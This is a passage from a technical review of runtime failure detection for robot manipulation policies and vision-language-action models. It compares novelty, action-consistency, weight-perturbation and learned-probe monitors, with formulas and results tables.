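The robot tests of Xu and colleagues show a milder form of the Close Box problem. When they set thresholds from normal conditions and then changed the towel, most scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful rollout. They suggest that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. That may be fair for some of them, but it is harder to accept as a general defence, because stopping a slow but successful fold leaves the towel unfolded. In simulation,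 the same kind of threshold kept working after the camera moved, so a changed view does not always cause false alarms.

### When novelty is worth an alarm

*EqC* (2026) objects to novelty monitors on principle because they penalise a policy for generalising well, and because policies often fail in familiar set-ups through slips, blocked views or accumulated control errors. The second objection is weaker, since a slip in a familiar scene produces an unfamiliar state, and logpZO did catch slipping nuts. Novelty monitors have trouble mainly with novelty that is present before the robot moves, such as a bigger box or an extra spatula.

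How much that novelty matters depends on the policy. Let *p* be the chance that a rollout fails once the scene is unfamiliar, *m* the cost of letting it fail and *c* the cost of stopping a rollout that would have succeeded. If stopping prevents the whole loss, it pays when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If a failure is four times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 20%. In Close Box the policy failed in 59% of rollouts with rescaled boxes, so stopping every one of them would be worthwhile, even though the monitor distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. In the can task the policy failed in only 16% of rollouts after the camera moved, so stopping them all would do more harm than good. As policies get better at handling change, *p* falls and the same novelty score becomes less useful.

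An alarm after 1.6 seconds might therefore be more useful as a check before the task starts. It could warn the operator that the box is outside the range where the policy has been tested, and the operator could then decide whether to go ahead. This would work less well for a VLA, because people use VLAs specifically to attempt tasks and scenes outside the calibration runs.

*RC-NF* (2026) keeps the broad alarm but identifies its cause afterwards. Its score is the negative log-likelihood from a flow model that also uses the robot's state. When the score crosses the threshold, a higher-level system decides whether the scene no longer matches the instruction, or the task is still valid but the robot has drifted off course. For example, if a ball falls out of the gripper on its way to a drawer, the instruction still applies and the robot only needs to return to a familiar state.

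### Filtering out harmless changes

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tries to prevent harmless novelty from raising an alarm. The method divides each camera image into patches and stores the mean and spread of each patch's features at every moment of the successful demonstrations. It scores a new image by comparing its patches with those stored for the best-matching moment, so a slow robot does not look abnormal merely for being late. The comparison also produces a heatmap of the unfamiliar patches. If too many patches exceed their limits, a VLM receives the heatmap, the current image, a reference image and a description of the task, and judges whether the change is harmless.

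Rolland and colleagues collected a dataset of ten household and industrial tasks, with harmless anomalies such as a person walking past in the background and real failures such as a spilled cup. People operated the robot in these recordings, so the team also tested their score on a learned policy performing a soldering task. Their score detected anomalies, harmless or not, with an AUROC of 0.705 on the dataset and 0.867 on soldering, compared with 0.652 and 0.826 for logpZO.

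When they then counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal observations that the unfiltered monitor did not flag dropped by 23% on soldering. With the VLM filter, the system detected 85.8% of failure observations and did not flag 74.8% of normal ones. These figures are for single observations, not whole rollouts, so they are not comparable with those of FAIL-Detect. The false-alarm rate per rollout could be much higher, since a single false alarm is enough for a rollout to count as one. The filter also dismissed some real failures.

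*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) instead narrows the monitor's input to pairs of objects, such as gripper and cup or cup and bowl. Before deployment, a VLM compares short clips of successful demonstrations and ranks how important each pair is at each stage. The policy learns to predict that importance, so the robot doesn't have to query the VLM while it runs. Each pair has its own RND score and threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm only if a pair's score exceeds its threshold while its predicted importance is above 0.5. An unusual bowl position therefore doesn't raise an alarm while the gripper is still reaching for the cup.

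Schneider and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm whose tasks were to put a cylinder in a bowl, stand up a fallen cup, and pour a ball from a cup into a bowl. They moved the objects around and put unrelated things in the background. Of 178 rollouts, 135 failed. The table shows the overall results, using the better of two versions of each general novelty score.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
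|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO, whole observation | 69.6% | 58.1% | 55.7% |
| RND, whole observation | 37.8% | 20.9% | 58.4% |
| PCA-kmeans, whole observation | 24.4% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| RND on object pairs, importance ignored | 85.9% | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| RND on object pairs, important pairs only | 58.5% | 11.6% | 73.4% |

The general scores performed far below the averages in FAIL-Detect, and in the cup-standing task one version each of RND and logpZO flagged all 60 rollouts, as in Close Box. The comparison puts these scores at some disadvantage. The policy represents the scene as many separate points, so Schneider and colleagues had to average the features or take their maximum to get a single vector, a step the original scores did not need. They also set the thresholds from 12 human demonstrations per task, and Agia and colleagues found that using demonstrations instead of the policy's own successful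 rollouts raises false alarms, at least for their action-based monitor.

Most of the improvement came from restricting the alarm to important pairs, which cut false alarms from 30 of the 43 successful rollouts to 5. In the pouring task, however, the monitor was slightly more accurate without the restriction, and in the bowl task the full method caught only a third of failures, fewer than plain RND. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* proposes another way to cut false alarms, which is to raise an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain at the same time. Schneider and colleagues found that this combination raised almost no false alarms but caught at most 10.4% of failures.

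None of these filters can catch a failure whose underlying score resembles that of a success. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in an object's position may stay within the range of successful runs, so a nut lying slightly askew on its peg could easily go undetected. Their monitor also has no access to contact forces. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to press buttons in a set order. If it presses them in the wrong order, each image may still match one from a successful demonstration.

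## Detecting erratic behaviour from the policy's own actions

The monitor that still worked with the rescaled boxes in the Close Box task uses only the actions that the policy proposes, so it doesn't require a model of normal images. It raises an alarm when successive action chunks are repeatedly inconsistent with one another.

### Two predictions for the same moment

When a policy predicts *h* steps and executes *k* of them before predicting again, successive chunks overlap for *h* − *k* steps. For example, a policy that predicts 16 steps and executes 8 predicts steps 9 to 16 twice.

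The policy makes the first prediction before seeing how steps 1 to 8 turn out, so that prediction depends on an implicit guess about where the robot and the nut will be by step 9. If the guess was right, the second prediction should roughly repeat the first, but if the nut has slipped, the new image may lead to quite different actions. Agia and colleagues base their monitor on this argument, expecting the guesses to be accurate under familiar conditions and to go wrong outside them. Large disagreement between predictions should therefore come before failure.

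Disagreement can also have harmless causes. If the nut slips, the policy has to change its plan to go back for it. If the policy can pass an obstacle on either side, it may by chance sample a path to the left in one chunk and a path to the right in the next. A single contradiction between two chunks is therefore weak evidence of failure.

### Why the spread of the actions misleads

A simpler monitor would sample many action chunks from one observation and measure their variance. This assumes that a failing policy produces scattered actions.

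Suppose an obstacle stands in the way, and half the sampled chunks pass 5 cm to its left while the other half pass 5 cm to its right. Either path works, but the variance of the sideways position is 25 cm². Now suppose instead that all the samples pass on the left at one prediction, all pass on the right at the next, and so on. The arm jitters in front of the obstacle and may hit it, but the variance is zero at each prediction, which is lower than for the policy that works.

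In tests by Agia and colleagues, variance detected only 26% of failures in the Close Box task. It also did poorly in PushT, pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, because actions varied highly in both successful and failed rollouts.

### STAC, step by step

Agia and colleagues instead propose a score called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency). It is one half of a monitor called Sentinel, which also uses a VLM to check whether the task is progressing.

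At every prediction, the policy samples a batch of chunks and the robot executes one of them. The batch has 256 chunks in tasks with many good solutions, such as PushT, and 32 in Close Box. STAC takes the overlapping part of each chunk, leaves out the commands that open or close the gripper, and compares the old batch with the new one. One suitable measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

*D* = E[κ(**a**, **a**′)] + E[κ(**b**, **b**′)] − 2 E[κ(**a**, **b**)],  κ(**x**, **y**) = exp(−‖**x** − **y**‖² / β)

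Here **a** and **a**′ come from the old batch, **b** and **b**′ come from the new one, and E is the average over all such pairs. The similarity function κ is 1 for identical actions and close to 0 for very different ones, and β determines how quickly it falls. The first two terms measure how similar the chunks are within each batch, and the third measures their similarity across batches. If both batches have the same mixture of actions, *D* is about zero, however varied the mixture is.

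The failure score is the sum of all distances so far in the rollout. Adding them up lets STAC detect slight but constant jitter, as well as unusually frequent contradictions. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the final sums from successful rollouts, 50 for each simulated task.

In the obstacle example, each chunk can be reduced to a single number, −5 cm or +5 cm. With β = 10 cm², κ is 1 for two chunks on the same side and practically 0 for two on opposite sides. If a share *p* of the old batch and a share *q* of the new batch pass on the left, the formula simplifies to *D* = 2(*p* − *q*)². The table follows three invented rollouts, each with five predictions and therefore four comparisons.

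| Rollout | Share passing on the left | Distances | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on one side | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Keeps switching | 0.5, 1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 1.28, 0.98, 1.28 | 0.5, 1.78, 2.76, 4.04 |
| Moves smoothly to the wrong place | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With a threshold of 1.2, the switching rollout triggers an alarm at the second comparison, and the smooth failure never triggers one. The first rollout also gains 0.5 when the policy settles on a side, although nothing is wrong.

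Comparing whole batches reduced false alarms. Agia and colleagues also tried a version that took only the executed chunk and measured its distance to the nearest sample in the new batch. With the rescaled boxes, that version flagged 73% of successful rollouts, compared with 7% for STAC.

### Jitter, and a cloth dropped too early

In PushT, STAC was the only score compared that had a balanced accuracy above 90%. In Close Box, it classified 96% of all rollouts correctly, detecting 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 6%. The novelty scores raised an alarm in every successful rollout with a rescaled box. Together, these results are good evidence that the policy's actions contain information about failure that the images alone don't.

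In the Close Box task, however, failures could be detected without comparing actions over time. A score that recomputes the diffusion policy's training loss on its own sampled actions was right in 94% of rollouts. Agia and colleagues suggest that Close Box allows fewer different solutions than PushT, where this score did worse.

STAC was also tested on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. With a threshold set from only 10 rollouts, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. These results are encouraging, but a different outcome in one rollout would change either rate by 10 percentage points.

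In PushT, STAC detected fewer failures when the policy predicted more often. It detected 95% of failures when the robot executed 8 steps before predicting again, 78% with 4 steps and 61% with 2. The scene changes little within two steps, so successive batches look alike even when the policy is failing. An engineer who shortens the interval to make the robot react faster may therefore weaken the monitor. If the robot executes each chunk to the end, successive predictions don't overlap, so STAC can't compare them.

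STAC's main weakness is the smooth failure in the last row of the table. Agia and colleagues tested it on changes that mostly led to consistent failures, using Close Box and a second task in which two robots cover an object with a cloth. STAC detected 44% of failures across the two tasks, but only 12% in the cloth task. There the policy typically let go of the cloth before reaching the object, with no hesitation visible in the chunks.

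### Slow checks and late alarms

Xu and colleagues found that STAC took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 samples, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO, and left it out of their robot tests because of the delay. Agia and colleagues had described the added computation as negligible, because a graphics processor can sample the whole batch in parallel. In Close Box, the robots take five steps a second and the policy predicts every four steps, so a 1.45-second check would still be running when the next one was due. A smaller batch would be faster, but Xu and colleagues warn that it makes the statistical comparison less reliable.

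The alarms also came late. The table gives average times in simulation steps under normal conditions. The last column is for a version of STAC that Xu and colleagues modified to use a threshold that varies over the rollout.

| Task | Successful rollout ends | STAC alarm, fixed threshold | STAC alarm, varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Can in bin | 116 | 384 | 306 |
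| Hammer passed between arms | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Frame and tool | 480 | 662 | 295 |

With the fixed threshold, alarms came, on average, after a successful robot would already have finished. Much of this delay comes from using a running total. Even in a good rollout, two batches never match exactly, so every comparison adds a little. Suppose each comparison adds 0.02, successful rollouts last about 30 comparisons, and the threshold is 0.7. A successful rollout then ends with a total of about 0.6. If an arm stalls above the peg and its chunks disagree no more than usual, its total passes 0.7 at the 36th comparison only because the rollout is still going. The alarm is correct, but a time limit would have caught the failure just as well.

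On the nut task, a simple time limit might have detected failures better than STAC. Successful rollouts lasted 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If their lengths follow a normal distribution, a limit of 184 steps would stop about 5% of them. It would also catch every failed rollout still running at that point, about 170 steps before STAC's average alarm.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports the same effect on other tasks. Running totals did much better where failures lasted far longer than successes, and the paper concludes that they detect failures mainly by their length. Length can't fully explain the 2024 results, though. In Close Box with normal boxes, STAC's alarms came after 7.2 seconds on average, well before the 24-second limit, so they seem to have been responses to something the policy did.

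The varying threshold made the average alarm earlier in all eight simulated settings, but it improved accuracy in only five. Accuracy here is a weighted average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. In the hammer task with the camera moved, it fell from 0.72 to 0.46. The original STAC still came first in 4 of the 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation, more than any score except logpZO. Its signal is useful, but it is slow to compute because it requires sampling, and its alarms come late because it relies on a running total.

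### Measuring hesitation by entropy

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* proposes FIPER, a monitor that still samples a batch of chunks but evaluates one prediction at a time. It builds on the observation that the good options in a manipulation task are usually distinct, such as passing left or right of an obstacle, or grasping from the side or from above. A policy that is working well should therefore produce tight groups of actions, one for each option, while one that is likely to fail should produce actions scattered between these groups.

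Entropy tells these two cases apart. FIPER sorts the sampled gripper positions for each future step into bins, and calculates

*E* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

where *p*ⱼ is the share of samples in bin *j*. The action-chunk entropy is the sum of these values over the whole chunk. If half the samples fall into a bin on the left and half into a bin on the right, *E* is log 2, or 0.69, no matter how far apart the bins are. If the samples spread evenly over eight neighbouring bins, *E* is log 8, or 2.08. With the two bins 10 cm apart and the eight bins each 1 cm wide, the variance would be 25 cm² in the first case and only about 5 cm² in the second, which is the wrong way round.

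Entropy also avoids the jump that STAC shows when a policy settles on one side. The policy's possible actions go from two groups to one, which lowers the entropy but raises the STAC score because the new actions appear to contradict the earlier ones.

FIPER combines this score with random network distillation on the policy's image embeddings. It sums each score over a window of recent predictions, so a long rollout does not by itself raise the total. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

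The tests covered five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, PushT, folding a rope into a pretzel shape, and pushing a chair. The last two were run on real robots. The table gives averages over the tasks. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum rollout length and covers only the failures that each monitor detected.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 68% | 0.42 |
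| logpZO | 69% | 0.35 |
| Random network distillation alone | 67% | 0.18 |
| Action-chunk entropy alone | 74% | 0.25 |
| FIPER (both scores) | 78% | 0.30 |

Entropy alone provides most of the improvement over STAC, and its advantage was largest in the sorting task, at 65% to 48%. STAC did better in the chair task, at 88% to 80%, and the two tied at 71% in PushT. STAC's PushT result is surprisingly low, since Agia and colleagues, who supplied the data, had reported over 90%. This is probably because STAC also ran with a limited window here. In the FIPER tests, running totals could be more accurate but raised alarms much later, so the two PushT figures may reflect different balances between accuracy and early detection.

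FIPER detected 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, with the same kind of threshold, the monitor caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful rollouts. Requiring both scores was clearly better in these tests, but the same combination missed most failures in Schneider and colleagues' robot tests. The threshold probably accounts for part of the gap. With a more conservative type of threshold, FIPER's own detection rate dropped to 59% and its false-alarm rate to 13%.

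The FIPER paper also chose the window length and threshold type that gave each monitor the best results across the five test tasks. Every monitor was tuned the same way, so the ranking may well hold for a new task, but all the absolute figures are probably too optimistic.

### One chunk at a time

Sampling a batch takes much more computation for a VLA than for a small diffusion policy. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found that STAC and action-chunk entropy were too slow to run in real time with a VLA, even with only 32 samples. They also point out that a delay makes the robot act on an older image, so it may drift into unfamiliar states.

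Their consistency score uses only the chunk that the policy produces anyway. On the overlap, it takes the average gap between the old and new gripper positions along each axis, and divides this by the distance that the gripper covers along that axis in the new plan. Suppose the two plans differ by 3 mm. If the gripper is lowering a nut and moves 4 mm within the overlap, the ratio is 0.75. If it is crossing the table and moves 40 mm, the ratio is 0.075. The same gap therefore counts for more in slow, precise work. (A minimum distance in the denominator keeps the ratio from exploding when the robot stands still.)

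If *c*ₜ is this ratio averaged over the three axes, the failure score is

*s*ₜ = 0.9 *s*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1 *c*ₜ

A single reading of 0.75 raises the score by only 0.075, but ten in a row bring it to 0.49. The smoothing addresses the problem Agia and colleagues had when comparing single chunks, because the effect of one random switch from left to right soon fades. Seligmann and colleagues report that the score needs this much smoothing to work well.

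VLA-FAIL's second score measures novelty as the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA's activations just before its output layer and the same activations on the training data. The monitor always computes these activations from the same noise so that random sampling doesn't affect the score. It raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both to cross.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six real-robot tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts for each policy. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that come in failed rollouts and recall is the detection rate. A perfect detector has an area of 1 and a random one has an area equal to the share of rollouts that failed, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. The table shows three tasks: precise work with blocks,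 a long drawer task whose rollouts vary widely in length, and a cup task that demonstrators had solved in several ways.

| Task and policy | STAC | Action-chunk entropy | Chunk consistency | Activation distance | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
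| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

In the cup task, the consistency score came within 0.01 of STAC for both policies with a fraction of the computation. This task should have been the hardest for a score that uses single chunks, because several different plans are good there. In the block task, the consistency score beat every other score in the table, including the combination, so adding the activation distance made the monitor worse. The case for combining the two is that the consistency score falls behind in the drawer task, and nobody knows in advance whether a new task will be more like the block task or the drawer task.

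STAC ranges from 0.18 to 0.98 and action-chunk entropy from 0.31 to 0.89. Both change sharply on the same task when the policy changes, so a score's good result with one VLA is weak evidence that it will work with another.

### Disturbing the policy's weights

All of these action scores depend on visible inconsistency in the policy's actions. A policy that has memorised where the plate used to be may produce the same wrong movement in every sample. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) argue that sampling mostly measures the randomness of a fixed network, and is less useful for showing whether the training data determined the right action for the current scene. To test whether it did, they make small random changes to the network's weights and check whether the actions change.

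For a weight matrix *W*₀ with *d* inputs, the changed version is

*W* = *W*₀ + (σ / √*d*) *AB*ᵀ

*A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random numbers, with 64 columns each, so a variant takes little memory. The number σ sets the strength of the disturbance. Lee and Har run the original policy and four variants from the same starting noise. Their failure score is the variance across the five action chunks, averaged over the last five predictions. The robot always executes the original policy's actions. If training has firmly determined what the policy does in a scene, the five chunks should be nearly identical.

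This score does not need chunks to overlap. In Lee and Har's tests, the policies executed every chunk to the end, so STAC and VLA-FAIL's consistency score would have had no overlapping actions to compare.

They ran π0.5 on 6,000 simulated rollouts in which objects had moved, the surroundings had changed, or the objects looked different. The average AUROC was 0.866 for the disturbed weights, 0.843 for action-chunk entropy, and 0.814 for the variance of ordinary samples. At the thresholds they set, the balanced accuracies were 76%, 71% and 71%, respectively. In one smooth failure of the kind STAC misses, the robot grasped a bowl correctly but set it down where the plate had stood in training. The score crossed its threshold before the robot set the bowl down.

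But ordinary sampling did almost as well in that group of tests, with an AUROC of 0.943 against 0.961, so the policy may have been less certain than its smooth movement suggests. In a harder group, also with moved objects, disturbing the weights gave an AUROC of only 0.640. Action-chunk entropy was better in all three groups of longer tasks.

The method requires no training, but it does require choosing σ. Lee and Har chose the value that best separated successes from failures under familiar conditions, so they needed some failed rollouts. The best value for π0.5 was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm that put a cup into a box. On the real arm, a value of 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance. The extra passes through the network also take time, though a single variant beside the original was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.852 in simulation.

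On the real arm, Lee and Har replaced the green cup used in training with a black one and recorded 30 successes and 20 failures. The disturbed-weights method reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.803 for ordinary sampling and 0.716 for action-chunk entropy. Random network distillation, which detects only unfamiliar activations, reached 0.948. Lee and Har suggest that in a single task with a restricted set-up, an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be one where the policy fails.

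## Classifiers trained on successes and failures

Lee and Har needed failed rollouts only to choose the strength of their disturbance, but a failure classifier learns from both successful and failed rollouts. An unfamiliar scene therefore doesn't have to raise the failure score if the policy usually succeeds there.

Early detectors each monitored a single policy. Wong, Tung and colleagues (2021), in *Error-Aware Imitation Learning from Teleoperation Data for Mobile Manipulation*, paired an error detector with a policy for a mobile robot. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, predicted failure by estimating the value of the current situation, roughly how well the policy can be expected to do from there. *SAFE* classes the first as a novelty method and the second as a classifier, but criticizes both kinds because most such detectors cover only one task or a few. Before giving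 a VLA a new instruction, users would have to collect rollouts of that task and train another detector.

### One probe for many tasks

SAFE is a single detector meant to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Its input comes from the VLA's last-layer activation vectors, just before the network turns them into actions. A VLA produces several of these vectors for each prediction, for example one per action token, so SAFE uses the first, the last or the average as a single vector **e**ₜ. A small network, called a probe, turns **e**ₜ into a failure score.

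The idea behind *SAFE* came from a plot of the activations of π0-FAST, a Physical Intelligence VLA that writes actions as compressed tokens. The activations were projected onto a plane without using any information about outcomes. Those from failing rollouts of different tasks gathered in the same region, and in one rollout they moved there when the robot dropped a pot. This may partly be because π0-FAST usually failed the same way in this simulator, whatever the task, with the arm becoming unstable and swinging out of the camera's view. The same plot for a real robot showed no clear separation between successes and failures.

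SAFE has two versions. The first uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network *g* with no memory. It squashes each output to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ and keeps a running total:

*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(**e**₁)) + … + σ(*g*(**e**ₜ))

The total can't exceed *t*. If *y*ᵢ is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, training minimises

*L* = Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ Σₜ (*t* − *s*ₜ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) Σₜ *s*ₜ]

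The second version uses an LSTM, which remembers earlier steps, and its score is a single value between 0 and 1. It trains with the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −Σᵢ Σₜ [*y*ᵢ log *s*ₜ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *s*ₜ)]

Both losses push scores up at every step of a failed rollout and down at every step of a successful one. The networks have one or two layers, and training usually takes less than a minute. At runtime the probe adds less than a millisecond, under 1% of the time π0 or π0-FAST takes to predict a chunk. Sampling ten chunks instead of one, as some of the action-based scores require, slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2.

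### How well it transfers to unseen tasks

The simulated tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, and SimplerEnv, which recreates tasks from real-robot datasets. Three VLAs, π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA, each attempted every LIBERO-10 task 50 times. OpenVLA is an open-source model that outputs one action at a time. SimplerEnv had four tasks for each of two robots, with 100 rollouts per task. In each test, the team held out three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks or one of the four SimplerEnv tasks, and trained the probe on the rest.

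In the real-robot test, π0-FAST controlled a Franka arm in 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. The team collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task and held out three tasks at a time.

Each novelty method here also used failure data, with one model of successful rollouts and one of failed rollouts. Its failure score was the difference between the two models' scores. The table gives AUROCs.

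| Score | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Franka, seen tasks | Franka, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| STAC, single chunk | 0.742 | 0.737 | 0.452 | 0.380 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |
| RND | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 0.458 |

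On unseen simulated tasks, the MLP version averaged 0.780, versus 0.739 for the best alternative. The novelty scores logpZO and RND, which did best in Xu and colleagues' single-task tests, scored lower, which *SAFE* attributes to overfitting to the training tasks.

The MLP's lead is less secure than it looks from the averages. It comes from the OpenVLA and SimplerEnv results. With π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the best alternatives did slightly better on unseen tasks, although they require sampling several chunks. The simulated results are also averages over only three random choices of held-out tasks, and the standard deviation of the MLP's AUROC across those choices was 5 to 12 points.

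On the Franka arm, the MLP's score dropped from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones. *SAFE* suggests that these tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common.

With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the probe flagged 40% of failures after the first step. Nothing can have gone wrong by then, so the probe was probably responding to a task or starting position that is difficult for the policy. Such a warning is useful as a forecast, but an operator can't conclude from it that the robot has made a mistake.

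### One label for the whole rollout

A failed rollout may go well for most of its length, yet SAFE's training labels every step of it a failure.

Suppose a monitor checks the nut task five times, and the nut slips just before the fourth check. Sensible outputs would be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The LSTM version's loss for this rollout is about 6.5, and 95% of it comes from the first three checks, even though their low scores were right. The MLP version's loss for the same outputs is 11.0, with 10.5 from those three checks. Each output is included in the running total at its own check and at every later one, so the first check counts five times and the last only once, which gives the most weight to the steps least likely to show a failure.

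The first three labels are wrong if the score is meant to show whether the robot is failing now, but all five are right if it is meant to predict whether the rollout will fail. Given enough data, a probe trained with cross-entropy would score an ordinary early step at the share of such steps that come from failed rollouts, which is a reasonable estimate of risk. But SAFE had only 210 training rollouts per VLA on LIBERO-10. With so few, a probe may fit coincidental details of the early steps in failed rollouts.

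### Finding the onset without step labels

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, a different group from the one that built the feeding-robot monitors, keep the whole-rollout labels but change the loss. Their method pairs a failed rollout with a successful one and compares only the highest score in each:

*L*₁ = max(0, *m* − max *s*(failure) + max *s*(success))

At least one step in the failed rollout must score higher than every step in the successful one by a margin *m*. The failed rollout's other steps can score low without penalty. If the failed nut rollout peaks at 0.9, a successful rollout peaks at 0.3 and *m* is 1, the loss is 0.4. Reducing the loss changes only the two peak scores.

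A second loss treats the step where the score rises most steeply as the onset of failure, and requires the average score from then on to exceed the earlier average by another margin. In the nut rollout, the steepest rise is from 0.2 to 0.8, at the fourth check. The score averages 0.13 before that check and 0.85 from it onward, which already satisfies a margin of 0.5. This works well for a sudden slip, but if an arm gradually stalls, the steepest rise may be a poor guide to when the trouble began.

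The table shows balanced accuracy on unseen tasks. VLABench is another simulated test set, and the last two rows come from a real xArm 6 robot arm.

| Test and policy | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, MLP | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 83.4% | 77.5% | 54.5% |
| LIBERO-10, π0 | 89.2% | 80.1% | 68.1% |
| VLABench, π0.5 | 71.3% | 64.1% | 67.4% |
| Cube tasks, π0.5 | 91.4% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
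| Kitchen tasks, π0.5 | 97.2% | 87.8% | 83.7% |

Hide-and-Seek scored highest in every row, though a simple nearest-neighbour distance came close on VLABench, at 70.4%. SAFE's MLP did better on cube tasks that were in the training data, at 99.2% against Hide-and-Seek's 96.6%.

Park and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling by giving every step its rollout's label and leaving the rest of their set-up unchanged. Balanced accuracy fell by about 19 points for both VLAs on LIBERO-10. This is good evidence that uniform labels hurt this kind of probe, but it exaggerates the problem for SAFE, because with OpenVLA the altered version reached only about 65%, well below SAFE's MLP.

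Most of the improvement came from the loss that compares peaks. On its own, it gave 82.5% with OpenVLA and 85.6% with π0, averaged over seen and unseen tasks. Adding the second loss raised these to 84.3% and 88.8%. The second loss alone gave about 60%, because the steepest rise in the scores is not very informative until the scores already have some relation to failure.

### Labelling a few rollouts step by step

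People can also mark the onset of failure by hand. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) do this for only a small share of the rollouts, because someone has to go through each one frame by frame. If the robot goes wrong and then recovers, they label only the steps in between as failure. A rollout in which the first grasp misses and the second works would therefore be labeled correctly throughout.

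The method first trains a probe on provisional labels computed from the policy's actions. These labels are higher when successive action chunks disagree and when movements are large. People then label the rollouts about which the probe is most uncertain, as measured by the average entropy of its outputs. The training data came from three LIBERO-10 tasks, and people labelled 15% of the rollouts, or at most two dozen.

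On the seven remaining tasks, Ma and colleagues measured how well the score separates individual failing steps from normal ones. With π0, the AUROC was 0.905, compared with 0.766 for SAFE's MLP. With π0-FAST, it was 0.858, slightly above STAC's 0.839. With OpenVLA, the better of two versions reached 0.665, just below the 0.677 of SAFE's LSTM. Ma and colleagues suggest that the provisional labels lose one of their main signals with OpenVLA, because it predicts one action at a time and its predictions never overlap.

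The provisional labels were poor by themselves. For π0, a probe trained only on them had a step-level AUROC of 0.337, well below chance. This may be because π0 often repeats nearly the same failed grasp. The chunks then agree with one another, which counts as a good sign in the provisional labels. An arm that freezes would probably also get a low label, because it moves very little.

Labelling randomly chosen rollouts raised the AUROC to 0.795, and labelling the most uncertain ones raised it to 0.929. When the first stage used whole-rollout labels instead of the provisional ones, the AUROC was still 0.870. The choice of rollouts to label therefore seems to matter more than the type of label used in the first stage.

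### Training on the steps before the failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, present a probe, VLA-TuG, that is meant to raise the alarm while the nut is still in the gripper. They argue that the steps after the slip only teach a probe what a failed rollout looks like once it is too late to prevent the failure. They therefore cut each failed rollout at the onset of the failure and label all the earlier steps a failure, whereas Ma and colleagues label those steps normal.

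The two choices are compatible because the scores serve different purposes. A robot that should stop once something has gone wrong needs the labels of Ma and colleagues. To act before a failure, a robot needs a score that rises while the scene still looks fine, which is possible only if the activations already contain information that predicts the failure.

Podolinsky and colleagues compared their labels with three alternatives: labelling the whole rollout a failure, labelling only a short window before the onset, and labelling that window and everything after it. Each alternative reduced early detection on LIBERO-X, a simulated test set with 218 tasks.

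The probe reads activations from a layer inside the VLM part of the policy and passes them to an LSTM. Google's Gemini produced the onset labels from video for about one cent per failed rollout, far less than human labeling would cost. Gemini's labels also served as the ground truth in testing, so any systematic error in their timing would affect both training and testing.

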